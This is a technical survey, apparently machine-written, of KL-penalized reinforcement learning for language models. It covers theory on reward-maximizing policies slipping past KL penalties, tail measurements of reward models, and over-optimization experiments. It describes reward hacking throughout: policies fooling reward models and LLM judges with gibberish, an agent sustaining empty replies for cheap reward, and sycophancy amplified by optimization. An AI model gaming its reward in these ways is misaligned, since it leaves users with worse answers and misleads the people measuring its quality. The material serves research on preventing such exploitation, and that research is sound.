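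4. After the event, at least about that fraction of the predictor's belief is on near-maximal reward seeking. A policy that acts this way has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about Δ · log 2.

The agent only has to wait for something new to happen before it can switch. If the switch takes 100 extra bits, the total KL over the rest of the agent's life is 69 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

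More training data barely helps. The bound does not depend on how much data the predictor was trained on. As data accumulates, the simplest events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, would be a worse penalty than KL. The penalty for moving a given amount of probability is the same wherever it goes, so the optimizer moves all of it to reward-maximizing actions, including ones that a perfectly trusted policy never takes. A chi-squared penalty can be much stricter than KL. Following a hypothesis with weight 2^(−100) can produce a chi-squared divergence of up to 10^30, compared with a KL divergence of 69. Caps on the density ratio therefore offer real protection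 when Δ is large, but little when the bad behavior is very simple.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Nobody can build the ideal predictor, which Cohen and colleagues use as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction. They treat near-maximal reward as a sign of danger because the reward is imperfect.

They looked for a weaker version of the effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral 8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, was both the student and the reference policy. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, and the agent's design limited its total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A constant penalty per token had proved hard to tune, because the agent either learned nothing or found a high-reward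 strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for many replies. The agent used much of its budget on its first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same pattern with moderate success. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, the untrained model won 88.7 percent of the time against the 20-nat agent and 84.7 percent against the 10-nat agent.

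In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues judge it implausible, without measuring it, that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They infer that the agent was farther from real teachers than from Mixtral. Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, some of it repetitive or broken, so it may have been imitating bad documents instead of expressing uncertainty about teachers. The experiment shows that an agent can sustain a simple, unhelpful pattern with little KL divergence from a predictor. It does not test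 the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general, because silence would be simple under any reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

They propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new reference policy keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain about a driver at an amber light. One gives a 70 percent chance of braking and a 30 percent chance of driving on, and the other gives 90 percent and 10 percent. The reference policy then assigns 70 percent to braking and 10 percent to driving on, and it asks a human for help with the remaining 20 percent probability.

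If the true description of the trusted person is in the set, this policy never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of it is therefore also within that budget of the person. An action the person never takes has probability zero at every temperature. The set contains the true description with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for staying in the set is low enough.

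A low threshold keeps more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Requests still become rare eventually, because the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. But nobody knows how to compute such a reference policy for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could leave out the hypothesis that matters. Staying close to human behavior may also prevent a more capable system from doing some useful things.

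## Measurements: how heavy the tails of reward models are

A KL penalty can fail at any temperature if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, so it matters how heavy the tails of rewards are in real systems. Most of the measurements below are of open reward models trained on human preferences. Their scores on ordinary text usually look light-tailed, but samples of a practical size provide little evidence about the rare outputs that strong optimization would favor.

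### Reading a tail from a sample

The simplest tool is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted reward samples against the values expected at the same ranks in a reference distribution, such as the normal. If the rewards follow that distribution up to shift and scale, the points lie on a straight line. The exponential is a more useful reference here because its tail is the borderline case for a finite normalizing constant Z. With the sampled rewards on the vertical axis, the points climb more and more steeply if the tail is heavier than exponential, and less and less steeply if it is lighter.

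The Hill estimator reduces the tail to a number. It compares the k largest rewards, x₁ to x_k, with the next one down:

H = (1/k) · Σ log( x_i / x_(k+1) )

If the tail falls as 1/xᵃ, H estimates 1/a, so a tail of 1/x³ gives about 0.33. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) explains that a small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k brings in values from the body of the distribution, where the power law no longer holds. Analysts therefore plot H against k and look for a flat stretch.

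A positive H does not by itself indicate a heavy tail. For a large sample from a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, H is about 0.21 when k covers the top 5 percent and 0.13 when it covers the top 1 percent, and it falls toward zero only slowly as that percentage shrinks. H also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward in the same sample lowers the top 5 percent value from 0.21 to about 0.035, although it leaves the reward-tilted target unchanged.

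Another method fits a curve to the amounts by which rewards exceed a high threshold. The curve's shape parameter, the tail index ξ, is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail that ends at a maximum. These cases match the three possible limiting distributions of the largest value in a sample, which *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) lists as Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull. An index of zero doesn't rule out a heavy tail, because the lognormal distribution and tails that fall as exp(−√x) are heavy-tailed but also have an index of zero in the limit.

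### What a sample leaves out

Suppose a reward is standard normal, except that one output in a million exploits a flaw and scores 100. A sample of 30,000 outputs has a 97 percent chance of containing no such output, in which case the rewards will look normally distributed in every plot. But the reward-tilted target puts most of its probability on the exploit at any temperature below about 7.

A sample of n outputs from the reference policy covers events down to a probability of about 1/n. A policy can reach events that rare at a divergence of log n, which is 10.3 nats for 30,000 outputs. A policy 20 nats from the reference may produce only outputs that the reference produces once in 500 million tries. Making the sample a thousand times larger extends this range by only 6.9 nats. Any claim about outputs too rare for the sample to cover is an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

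Even within the sampled range, estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) documents three ways this happened with toxicity scores for text from four language models. The scores came from a classifier rather than a reward model, but the statistics are the same.

The first problem was sample size. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test in the pilot did not reveal the problem. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two tail indices requires at least 1,570 values above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires four times as many.

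The second error came from the scale of the scores. The classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1, and on that scale the estimated indices at the 95th percentile ran from 0.91 to 1.21. Those values would indicate very heavy tails, which a quantity that cannot exceed 1 cannot have. After the scores were converted to log-odds, the estimates at the 99th percentile lay between −0.18 and 0.00. The tail that matters for training is the tail of the number used as the reward, so a developer who trains on log-odds needs to examine log-odds.

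Finally, the result depended on the threshold. Of five thresholds between the 95th and 99th percentiles, only one gave estimates suggesting that two of the language models had different tails, and the estimates at neighboring thresholds did not support this difference.

### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues examined a small OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Both did reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, each starting from five random tokens and at most 133 tokens long.

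| Reward model | Outputs scored | Quantile plots | Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Close to normal | Not reported |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier than normal; one outlier on the exponential plot | About 0.20 among the highest values, unstable lower down |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal; bends downward on the exponential plot | Never settles |

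The first and last rows suggest light tails, but the middle row is ambiguous. If accurate, its Hill estimate of 0.20 means a tail of 1/x⁵, which is heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart. But a sample from a normal distribution can also produce that value, and Kwa and colleagues consider the plots consistent with either kind of tail. A larger sample of the same kind might not quickly show which it is, because the largest of 30,000 draws from a 1/x⁵ tail that starts at 1 is typically only about 8.

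They rightly give more weight to the Llama texts, because the theorems concern the reward's distribution under the reference policy, and nobody would use random tokens as a reference policy. But as Zhou points out, they did not fit a tail index or check its stability across thresholds. With 800 values in the top 5 percent of the Llama sample, the standard error of such an index would have been about 0.035, which is small enough to rule out many power laws if the fitted curve was the right one.

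### Newer reward models

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, studied the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a later and much stronger reward model, to predict how much best-of-n gains from more samples. They took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and compared the top 20 percent of scores with the upper part of a normal distribution. The fit was very close (R² of 0.996 and 0.999), and closer than when they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores (0.985 and 0.971). The scores for nine other partial answers also had an irregular body and a normal-looking upper tail.

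This is the best evidence here for light tails in a modern reward model, because it holds the prompt and the opening of the answer fixed. The reward-tilted target has a separate Z for each prompt, so the relevant tails are those within a prompt. Pooling prompts can mislead, since a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads looks heavier-tailed than any one of them. Still, R² mostly reflects the thousand or so points in the fitted region, and the last few points have little influence on it.

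Other work suggests that the shape varies from prompt to prompt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots 8,192 scores for each of four prompts, chosen without regard to their rewards, and finds that the distributions need not be normal. This doesn't show that they are heavy-tailed, since skewed or bounded distributions aren't normal either. Hsu and colleagues computed a Hill estimate for each of 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses per prompt, and found a wide range. But they first rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and then measured the gap below the maximum, so a "heavy tail" in their sense means that many responses score close to the maximum. This is nearly the opposite of a few responses having enormous scores, so their results are not evidence for catastrophic Goodhart.

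Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Rényi penalty, remark that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. They say this is why they made rewards artificially heavy-tailed in their training experiments. The one distribution they plot before that change, from a small reward model of their own, also looks light-tailed.

When the reward is a rubric score from 0 to 10 or the result of a pass/fail test, it has a maximum, so Z is always finite. But at β = 0.1, the likelihood of a 10 is still e^100 times that of a 0. Kwa and colleagues also describe a stock-trading agent, but they did not measure any agent's rewards, and light tails in a preference model give no reason to expect light tails in trading profits.

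### Searching for high scores

Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 7B-chat. They then considered a policy that behaves like Llama 99 percent of the time and outputs this sequence in the remaining 1 percent. Its divergence from Llama is

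0.01 · ( log 0.01 + 1,339.7 ) = 13.35 nats

The printed formula has a minus sign before 1,339.7, but the stated result is correct. The gain in average reward is 1 percent of the difference between 2.2377 and Llama's usual reward. The stated gain is 0.0257, but the printed subtraction, 2.2377 − 0.3329, would make it 0.019. The stated gain follows if Llama's usual reward was −0.3329, which makes the difference 2.5706.

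Either way, the sequence is a very poor use of 13.35 nats for the optimizer. With the same amount, a policy could restrict itself to the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs, which would raise the average reward by almost 5 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. By the crossover formula, the temperature would have to be below about 0.002 for the sequence to overtake an output with Llama's usual reward and a probability near one.

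The reason is that the sequence is so improbable, at about 10 nats for each of its 133 tokens, which is close to the figure for tokens chosen at random. The result therefore shows that one particular string is harmless under a KL penalty, but it is weaker evidence about a flaw shared by a large class of texts.

Later searches found much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model without any KL penalty to find text that the Skywork model overrates. Its gibberish had an average reward of 43.78, compared with 17.48 for reference answers by GPT-5 and −3.42 for random token sequences. All 800 responses they tested outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Sampling only random sequences would have given no hint of this, since the best of eight averaged −2.33.

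Scores like these do not prove that the tail is heavy. The spread among the random sequences implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.64, which puts the gibberish about 73 standard deviations above their average. Random draws from a normal distribution would almost never produce such a value, but there are so many possible sequences of 2,048 tokens that, if their rewards were normally distributed, the highest would lie about 220 standard deviations above the average. Very large rewards can therefore exist even if the distribution is light-tailed. Their importance under a KL penalty depends on how probable they are under the reference policy. Much of the gibberish consists of repeated fragments, and language models tend to predict repetition easily once it has begun, so these texts may be less improbable than random ones.

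Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of attack with a KL penalty and found that the trained policy's rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A Rényi penalty reduced the excess. These results describe a policy that had already learned to exploit the reward model, but whether the posterior exists depends on the tail under the reference policy, before training. Their plots of the attack do not show that tail.

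### Light-tailed rewards, light-tailed errors and independent errors

The measurements support the claim that open preference models have light-tailed rewards on ordinary text, as far into the tail as the samples reach. If the rewards are also light-tailed beyond that range, a policy cannot get very high proxy reward at almost no divergence, because the theorem that bounds expected utility when utility is light-tailed applies equally to the reward. Over-optimization would still be possible at larger divergences.

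The tail estimates above use the reward alone, so they don't directly show whether the reward error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of light-tailed error, because they do not expect heavy tails in utility and error to cancel. Such cancellation seems more plausible if some outputs do extreme harm. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 3 to plausible financial advice that costs the user a million, and we count that loss as a utility of −1,000,000. The reward is unremarkable, but the error (reward minus utility) is 1,000,003. To detect such errors, researchers would need an independent measure of utility for the same outputs, including the rare disastrous ones.

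Independence concerns how error and utility vary together, so measuring reward tails alone cannot establish it, however large the sample. The gibberish results hint at the dependence that Kwa and colleagues suspect, because selecting for high reward would never do worse than chance if errors were independent of utility, and gibberish is clearly worse than a typical answer. The results would be a direct counterexample to independence only if such text also made up much of the high-scoring tail of an ordinary language model's outputs.

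## Training experiments: true quality as optimization against a reward model continues

Over-optimization can still occur at larger divergences when the reward error has light tails. Training experiments often show it, with true quality rising, peaking and then falling while the proxy reward keeps climbing. It is much less clear that heavy tails cause any of these falls. The one group of experiments that varies the tail directly doesn't separate the effect of the tail from the effect of a stronger penalty.

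### A reward model in place of human judges

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score counts as true utility by definition, so they could measure the reward error as it grew.

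They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the fitted curves are

Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy model, and b is unrelated to the temperature β. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. After that, both formulas fall without limit.

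Gao, Schulman and Hilton found these formulas by trial, not from theory. But after they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models and more labels both reduced the harm from over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so the same divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization under different methods.

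Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The gold score followed the same curve as in an unpenalized run but leveled off sooner, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Müller and Cayci's theorem is a reason to expect something similar, since in idealized training the penalized optimum lies on the path of unpenalized reward maximization.

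This result counts against the idea that a closer match to the posterior is safer. Of all policies at a given divergence, the reward-tilted target has the highest proxy reward. The penalized runs therefore came closer to the proxy reward an exact posterior would achieve, and as far as anyone could measure, the extra proxy reward was all error. The researchers warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also noticed that their training algorithm's limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

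### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

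Win rates again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Most runs with a low β peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The OpenAI formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about as well as a quadratic in d. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization under IPO.

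Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is then minimized whenever the policy makes the first two answers equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent does this, and so does one that gives each 0.1 percent and the remaining 99.8 percent to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

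Neither a poor match to the posterior nor a heavy upper tail in the implicit reward can explain over-optimization in DPO. DPO treats β · log(π(x)/π0(x)) as the policy's implicit reward, and every policy is the exact reward-tilted target for that reward. A DPO policy therefore matches its own posterior exactly throughout training, even while its quality falls in these experiments. The implicit reward can't have a heavy upper tail because the density ratio π/π0 averages at most 1 under π0. By Markov's inequality, the probability under π0 that the implicit reward exceeds x is then at most exp(−x/β).

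### How quality can fall when tails are light

Separately trained reward models present the same puzzle, since the ones Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. They think dependence between error and utility is a more likely explanation than heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

A short calculation favors dependence. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X the error. Differentiating the target's average utility with respect to 1/β gives

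dE[V] / d(1/β) = Cov(U, V) = Var(V) + Cov(X, V)

with each term taken under the target at that temperature. If X and V are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent under the target, because the likelihood splits into a factor for each. The last term is then zero, and utility can't fall as β falls, however heavy the tails, as long as the target exists. Along this path, utility peaks where the covariance of U and V reaches zero, which is where the reward model's scores stop tracking quality among the outputs that the policy now produces.

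Under best-of-n with independent heavy-tailed errors, quality can rise and then sink back toward its starting level, but not below it, because a better output always needs less error to be selected. A fall below the starting level therefore suggests that error and quality are dependent. Both OpenAI formulas imply such a fall at large divergences, and the language model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with no penalty ended far below its starting score. These results don't prove dependence, since real training can also damage a network in ways that exact selection can't.

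Gao, Schulman and Hilton similarly attribute most of the observed fall in the gold score to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They calculate that the gold score would rise steadily with the proxy score if utility were normally distributed and the noise were independent and either normal or tightly bounded.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when optimization spreads an undesirable trait, such as telling users what they want to hear. The target multiplies the odds of the trait by the average of exp(r/β) among outputs with it, divided by the average among outputs without it. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are sycophantic, with a true utility of −2 and normally distributed scores with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The other answers have standard normal scores that equal their true utility.

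| Temperature | Sycophantic answers | Average proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| β = 2 | 9% | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| β = 1 | 11% | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.65 | 18% | 1.80 | 0.89 |
| β = 0.5 | 33% | 2.66 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.7% | 8.49 | −1.98 |

True utility rises, peaks and then collapses, even though every distribution here has normal tails. The reward model gives sycophantic answers lower scores on average, and optimization at β = 2 makes them slightly rarer. They dominate at low temperatures because their scores vary more, so they make up a larger share of the answers with the very highest scores.

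### Training on rewards made heavy-tailed

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Rényi penalty, deliberately changed the tail. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on dialogues and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model on human preferences. They used a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model only for evaluation.

They put the proxy reward on a common scale and then raised its absolute value to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates extreme scores. If the original reward has a normal tail, any power above 2 makes it heavy-tailed. For each power, they trained with Rényi penalties of every whole order from 1 (the KL divergence) to 10, always at β = 1. The training method, GRPO, sampled four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They trained for up to 1,500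 steps and tested the policy on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

With the KL penalty and powers above 1, the proxy reward generally kept climbing as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. With the original reward, the two scores separated much less. Under orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and then leveled off, and it did not collapse sharply at any power.

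Zhang and colleagues then tested untransformed rewards. They trained a policy to search for text that a strong reward model overrates, and scored the results with a second reward model. This kind of attack had elsewhere produced high-scoring gibberish. Under the KL penalty, the second model's score rose and then declined as the attacked model's score increased. Under orders 2 and 4, both scores rose together and flattened out.

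These results fit the theory that KL penalizes rare, extreme outputs too little. But true quality fell as the policy moved farther from the reference policy, which is the familiar kind of over-optimization. Catastrophic Goodhart, as the theorem defines it, would produce a very high proxy reward at a KL divergence near zero. Kwa and colleagues had expected real training to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence. Each run also sampled at most about 48,000 answers, too few to have much chance of finding the one-in-a-billion outputs that dominate the theoretical examples.

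### What the comparison leaves unmatched

Zhang and colleagues note that the Rényi divergence between two policies never decreases as its order rises, so at a fixed β a higher order is a stronger penalty. If a policy raises the probability of an exploit from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, the penalty at β = 1 is 0.60 under KL, 4.6 under order 2 and 6.7 under order 10. For small changes spread over many outputs, the divergence of order α is about α times the KL divergence, so order 10 at β = 1 restrains these changes about as much as KL does at β = 10.

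A stronger penalty alone could produce the curves they observed. In the OpenAI experiments, more KL penalty also made the gold score level off earlier, without raising the curve. The Rényi runs may have stopped before the point where quality starts to fall. Zhang and colleagues also plot the evaluator's score against the proxy reward and find that the score keeps rising under orders 2 and above. This would rule out that explanation if those runs reached proxy rewards where the KL run's score was already falling, but their claim covers only the range that each run reached.

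The power transform causes a second problem by changing the reward's scale as well as its tail. Raising scores to the 8th power widens the gap between scores of 1 and 1.5 from 0.5 to 24.6. At β = 1, this increases the factor by which the odds favor the better answer from 1.6 to 50 billion. For scores of 0 and 0.5, the factor falls from 1.6 to 1.004. The transformed runs therefore have a far lower effective temperature among high-scoring answers, and any reward model with a flaw near the top of its range could fail at such a temperature, whatever its tail.

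Standard GRPO may remove some of this difference, since it computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If Zhang and colleagues kept that division, it would largely cancel the change of scale. It would also cap advantages in a group of four at about 1.7, however extreme the reward, so the heavy tail would mostly disappear from the training signal too.

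As one check that the transform fattens the tails, they average exp(t·r) over sampled rewards and give figures for t = −0.4. This checks the wrong tail, because a negative t gives most weight to the lowest rewards, while catastrophic Goodhart depends on the highest.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward untransformed and added heavy-tailed random noise. The evaluator's score again rose and leveled off, but they ran only orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages zero for every answer, so if it is redrawn at each scoring, it raises no answer's expected reward and gives the policy no new error to exploit. In that case, the experiment tests whether training tolerates noisy scores, not what happens when the policy can exploit heavy-tailed error.

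A matched comparison would rescale the transformed rewards to a common spread, then sweep β separately for each combination of order and power. It would compare the best evaluator score achievable under each penalty, and the evaluator scores at equal proxy reward and at equal KL. It would also need repeated runs and a way to choose β without the evaluator, which a developer wouldn't have.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies the KL coefficient for two training algorithms and plots final reward against final divergence. The two curves are nearly the same, but the reward comes from a reward model, not an independent measure of quality. Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties, each at its own best coefficient, and found that chi-squared had little advantage.

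### Sweeping the strength of the KL penalty

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several KL coefficients on mathematics problems. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a pass/fail check on its answers until its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems outside the training data, was about to decline. They then made this best checkpoint the reference policy and resumed training with each coefficient.

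With no KL penalty, accuracy on AIME24 fell at once. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it fell after a delay. With β = 1.0, it held steady but stopped improving. A second way of estimating the KL penalty gave the same pattern. When the original base model was used as the reference policy instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

The same kind of check supplied the reward in training and the score in testing, so the gap is between familiar and new problems, not between a proxy and true utility. The decline more likely comes from how the network learns than from the target policy it is supposed to match. Suppose the reference policy solves a training problem in 5 percent of attempts. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, which makes 99.9 percent of answers correct. The two lower temperatures give practically the same target, which is the reference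 policy restricted to correct answers in their original proportions. A model that matched this target would have no obvious reason to get worse at new problems. Even at β = 1, the target would raise the success rate on the training problem from 5 to 12.5 percent.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured true reward while training against a flawed proxy. They trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as the judge. Although the judge had the correct answer, the trained model learned to fool it, so its true accuracy collapsed. They propose penalizing the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. Across their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty.

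Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference policy to the current policy from time to time. In exact arithmetic, a reset only lowers the temperature: reweighting π0 by exp(r/β) twice gives π0(x) · exp(2r(x)/β), up to normalization, which is the target at β/2. Yet they found that resets did better than gradually lowering β, which did better than a fixed β. Two procedures that lead to the same sequence of posteriors can therefore produce models of different quality. They attribute the advantage of resets to the same preference for flat regions of the reward, where they argue the reward is more accurate.

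No single KL coefficient seems to suit every model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) also used a gold reward model and tried coefficients from 0 to 0.2. The value they chose ranged from 0.005 for some models to 0.1 for others. Their own method leaves the penalty alone and gives less weight to answers that training would discourage rather than encourage if the reward model changed slightly. It had the highest gold-model win rate in most of their tests.

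Some developers have dropped the KL penalty when the reward comes from an automatic check. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a flawed reward but does not correct the flaw.

Choosing β well requires some knowledge of where true quality peaks. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to predict the gain in human ratings before any optimization, using repeated ratings and the exponential form of the target. It does so for small divergences. The covariance formula explains why this is possible, since the initial slope depends only on how proxy and quality vary together under the reference policy, whose outputs people can rate. The location of the peak, however, depends on outputs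 that the reference policy may almost never produce.

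## Training experiments: what models converge to under a weak KL penalty

When an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, the reward-tilted target at a low temperature is nearly the reference policy conditioned on the answer being right, so the correct answers keep their original proportions. Networks trained with a weak KL penalty often concentrate on a few correct answers instead, and researchers disagree about whether the objective, the network or the update rule causes this.

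### What the ideal target predicts

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the target for rewards of 0 and 1. If the reference policy is right with probability A, the target is right with probability

μ = A · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A · exp(1/β) )

Reaching 90 percent accuracy takes a β of 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the accuracy first and calculating β from it.

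The target multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, which is never less than 1. A model that matched the target would therefore have at least the reference model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, on every problem. In real training, however, *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes frequent declines in multi-attempt performance while single-attempt accuracy improves, and Dymetman notes that pass@k for large k sometimes drops below the reference model's. On the training problems, such a drop means the model has failed to match its posterior, but on new problems it could also come from how the network generalizes.

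### When the network cannot represent the target

Dymetman mainly blames the limits of what a network can represent. A model that writes one token at a time can easily memorize a single correct answer, but giving every correct answer its proper share of probability is much harder. To do that, the model must compute at each token how likely each continuation is to end correctly. He cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no standard language model can do this.

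Training then minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖q), over the policies that the network can represent. Of two policies, the more accurate one scores higher if its advantage in accuracy exceeds β times its extra divergence from π0. Suppose the reference policy π0 is right half the time, with 100 equally likely correct answers, and the network can either keep all 100 at 95 percent accuracy or give one of them every time. The divergences from π0 are 0.49 and 5.30, so the single-answer policy scores higher when β is below about 0.01.

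Minimizing reverse KL to the conditioned reference policy q doesn't work, because the divergence is infinite for any policy π that gives wrong answers any probability. The forward divergence KL(q‖π) stays finite and penalizes a model for missing correct answers. Dymetman recommends forward KL or a compromise between the two, and cites experiments in which moving toward forward KL preserved more diversity.

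Dymetman's own experiment uses a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the reference policy produces one of them about 35 percent of the time. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so it can't directly match the last token to the first. Dymetman trained it for 8,000 steps of exact gradient ascent at each temperature. The table gives results for the sequence 000, which came to dominate. The exact-target column is calculated from his reported distances.

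| Temperature | 000 under the exact target | 000 under the trained model | Entropy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 26% | 37% | 2.52 |
| β = 0.2 | 33% | 63% | 1.10 |
| β = 0.1 | 33% | 97% | 0.22 |
| β = 0.01 | 33% | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The reference policy conditioned on being right has an entropy of about 2.0. Eight randomly generated reference policies all gave the same pattern.

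Limited representation explains why the model collapses from nine correct sequences to three, but the further collapse to one is a failure of optimization. A model that conditions on only the previous token can be perfectly accurate on at most three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222. A policy that kept those three in their reference proportions would be as accurate as always writing 000 and would have a smaller divergence from π0, about 1.7 nats instead of 2.2, so its penalized reward would be higher at every temperature.

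Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that conditions on both earlier tokens and can represent the target exactly. At low temperatures, the model still collapsed toward a single answer because of the steep early gain in accuracy. Starting training from a solution found at a moderate temperature greatly reduced the collapse.

### The target or the update rule

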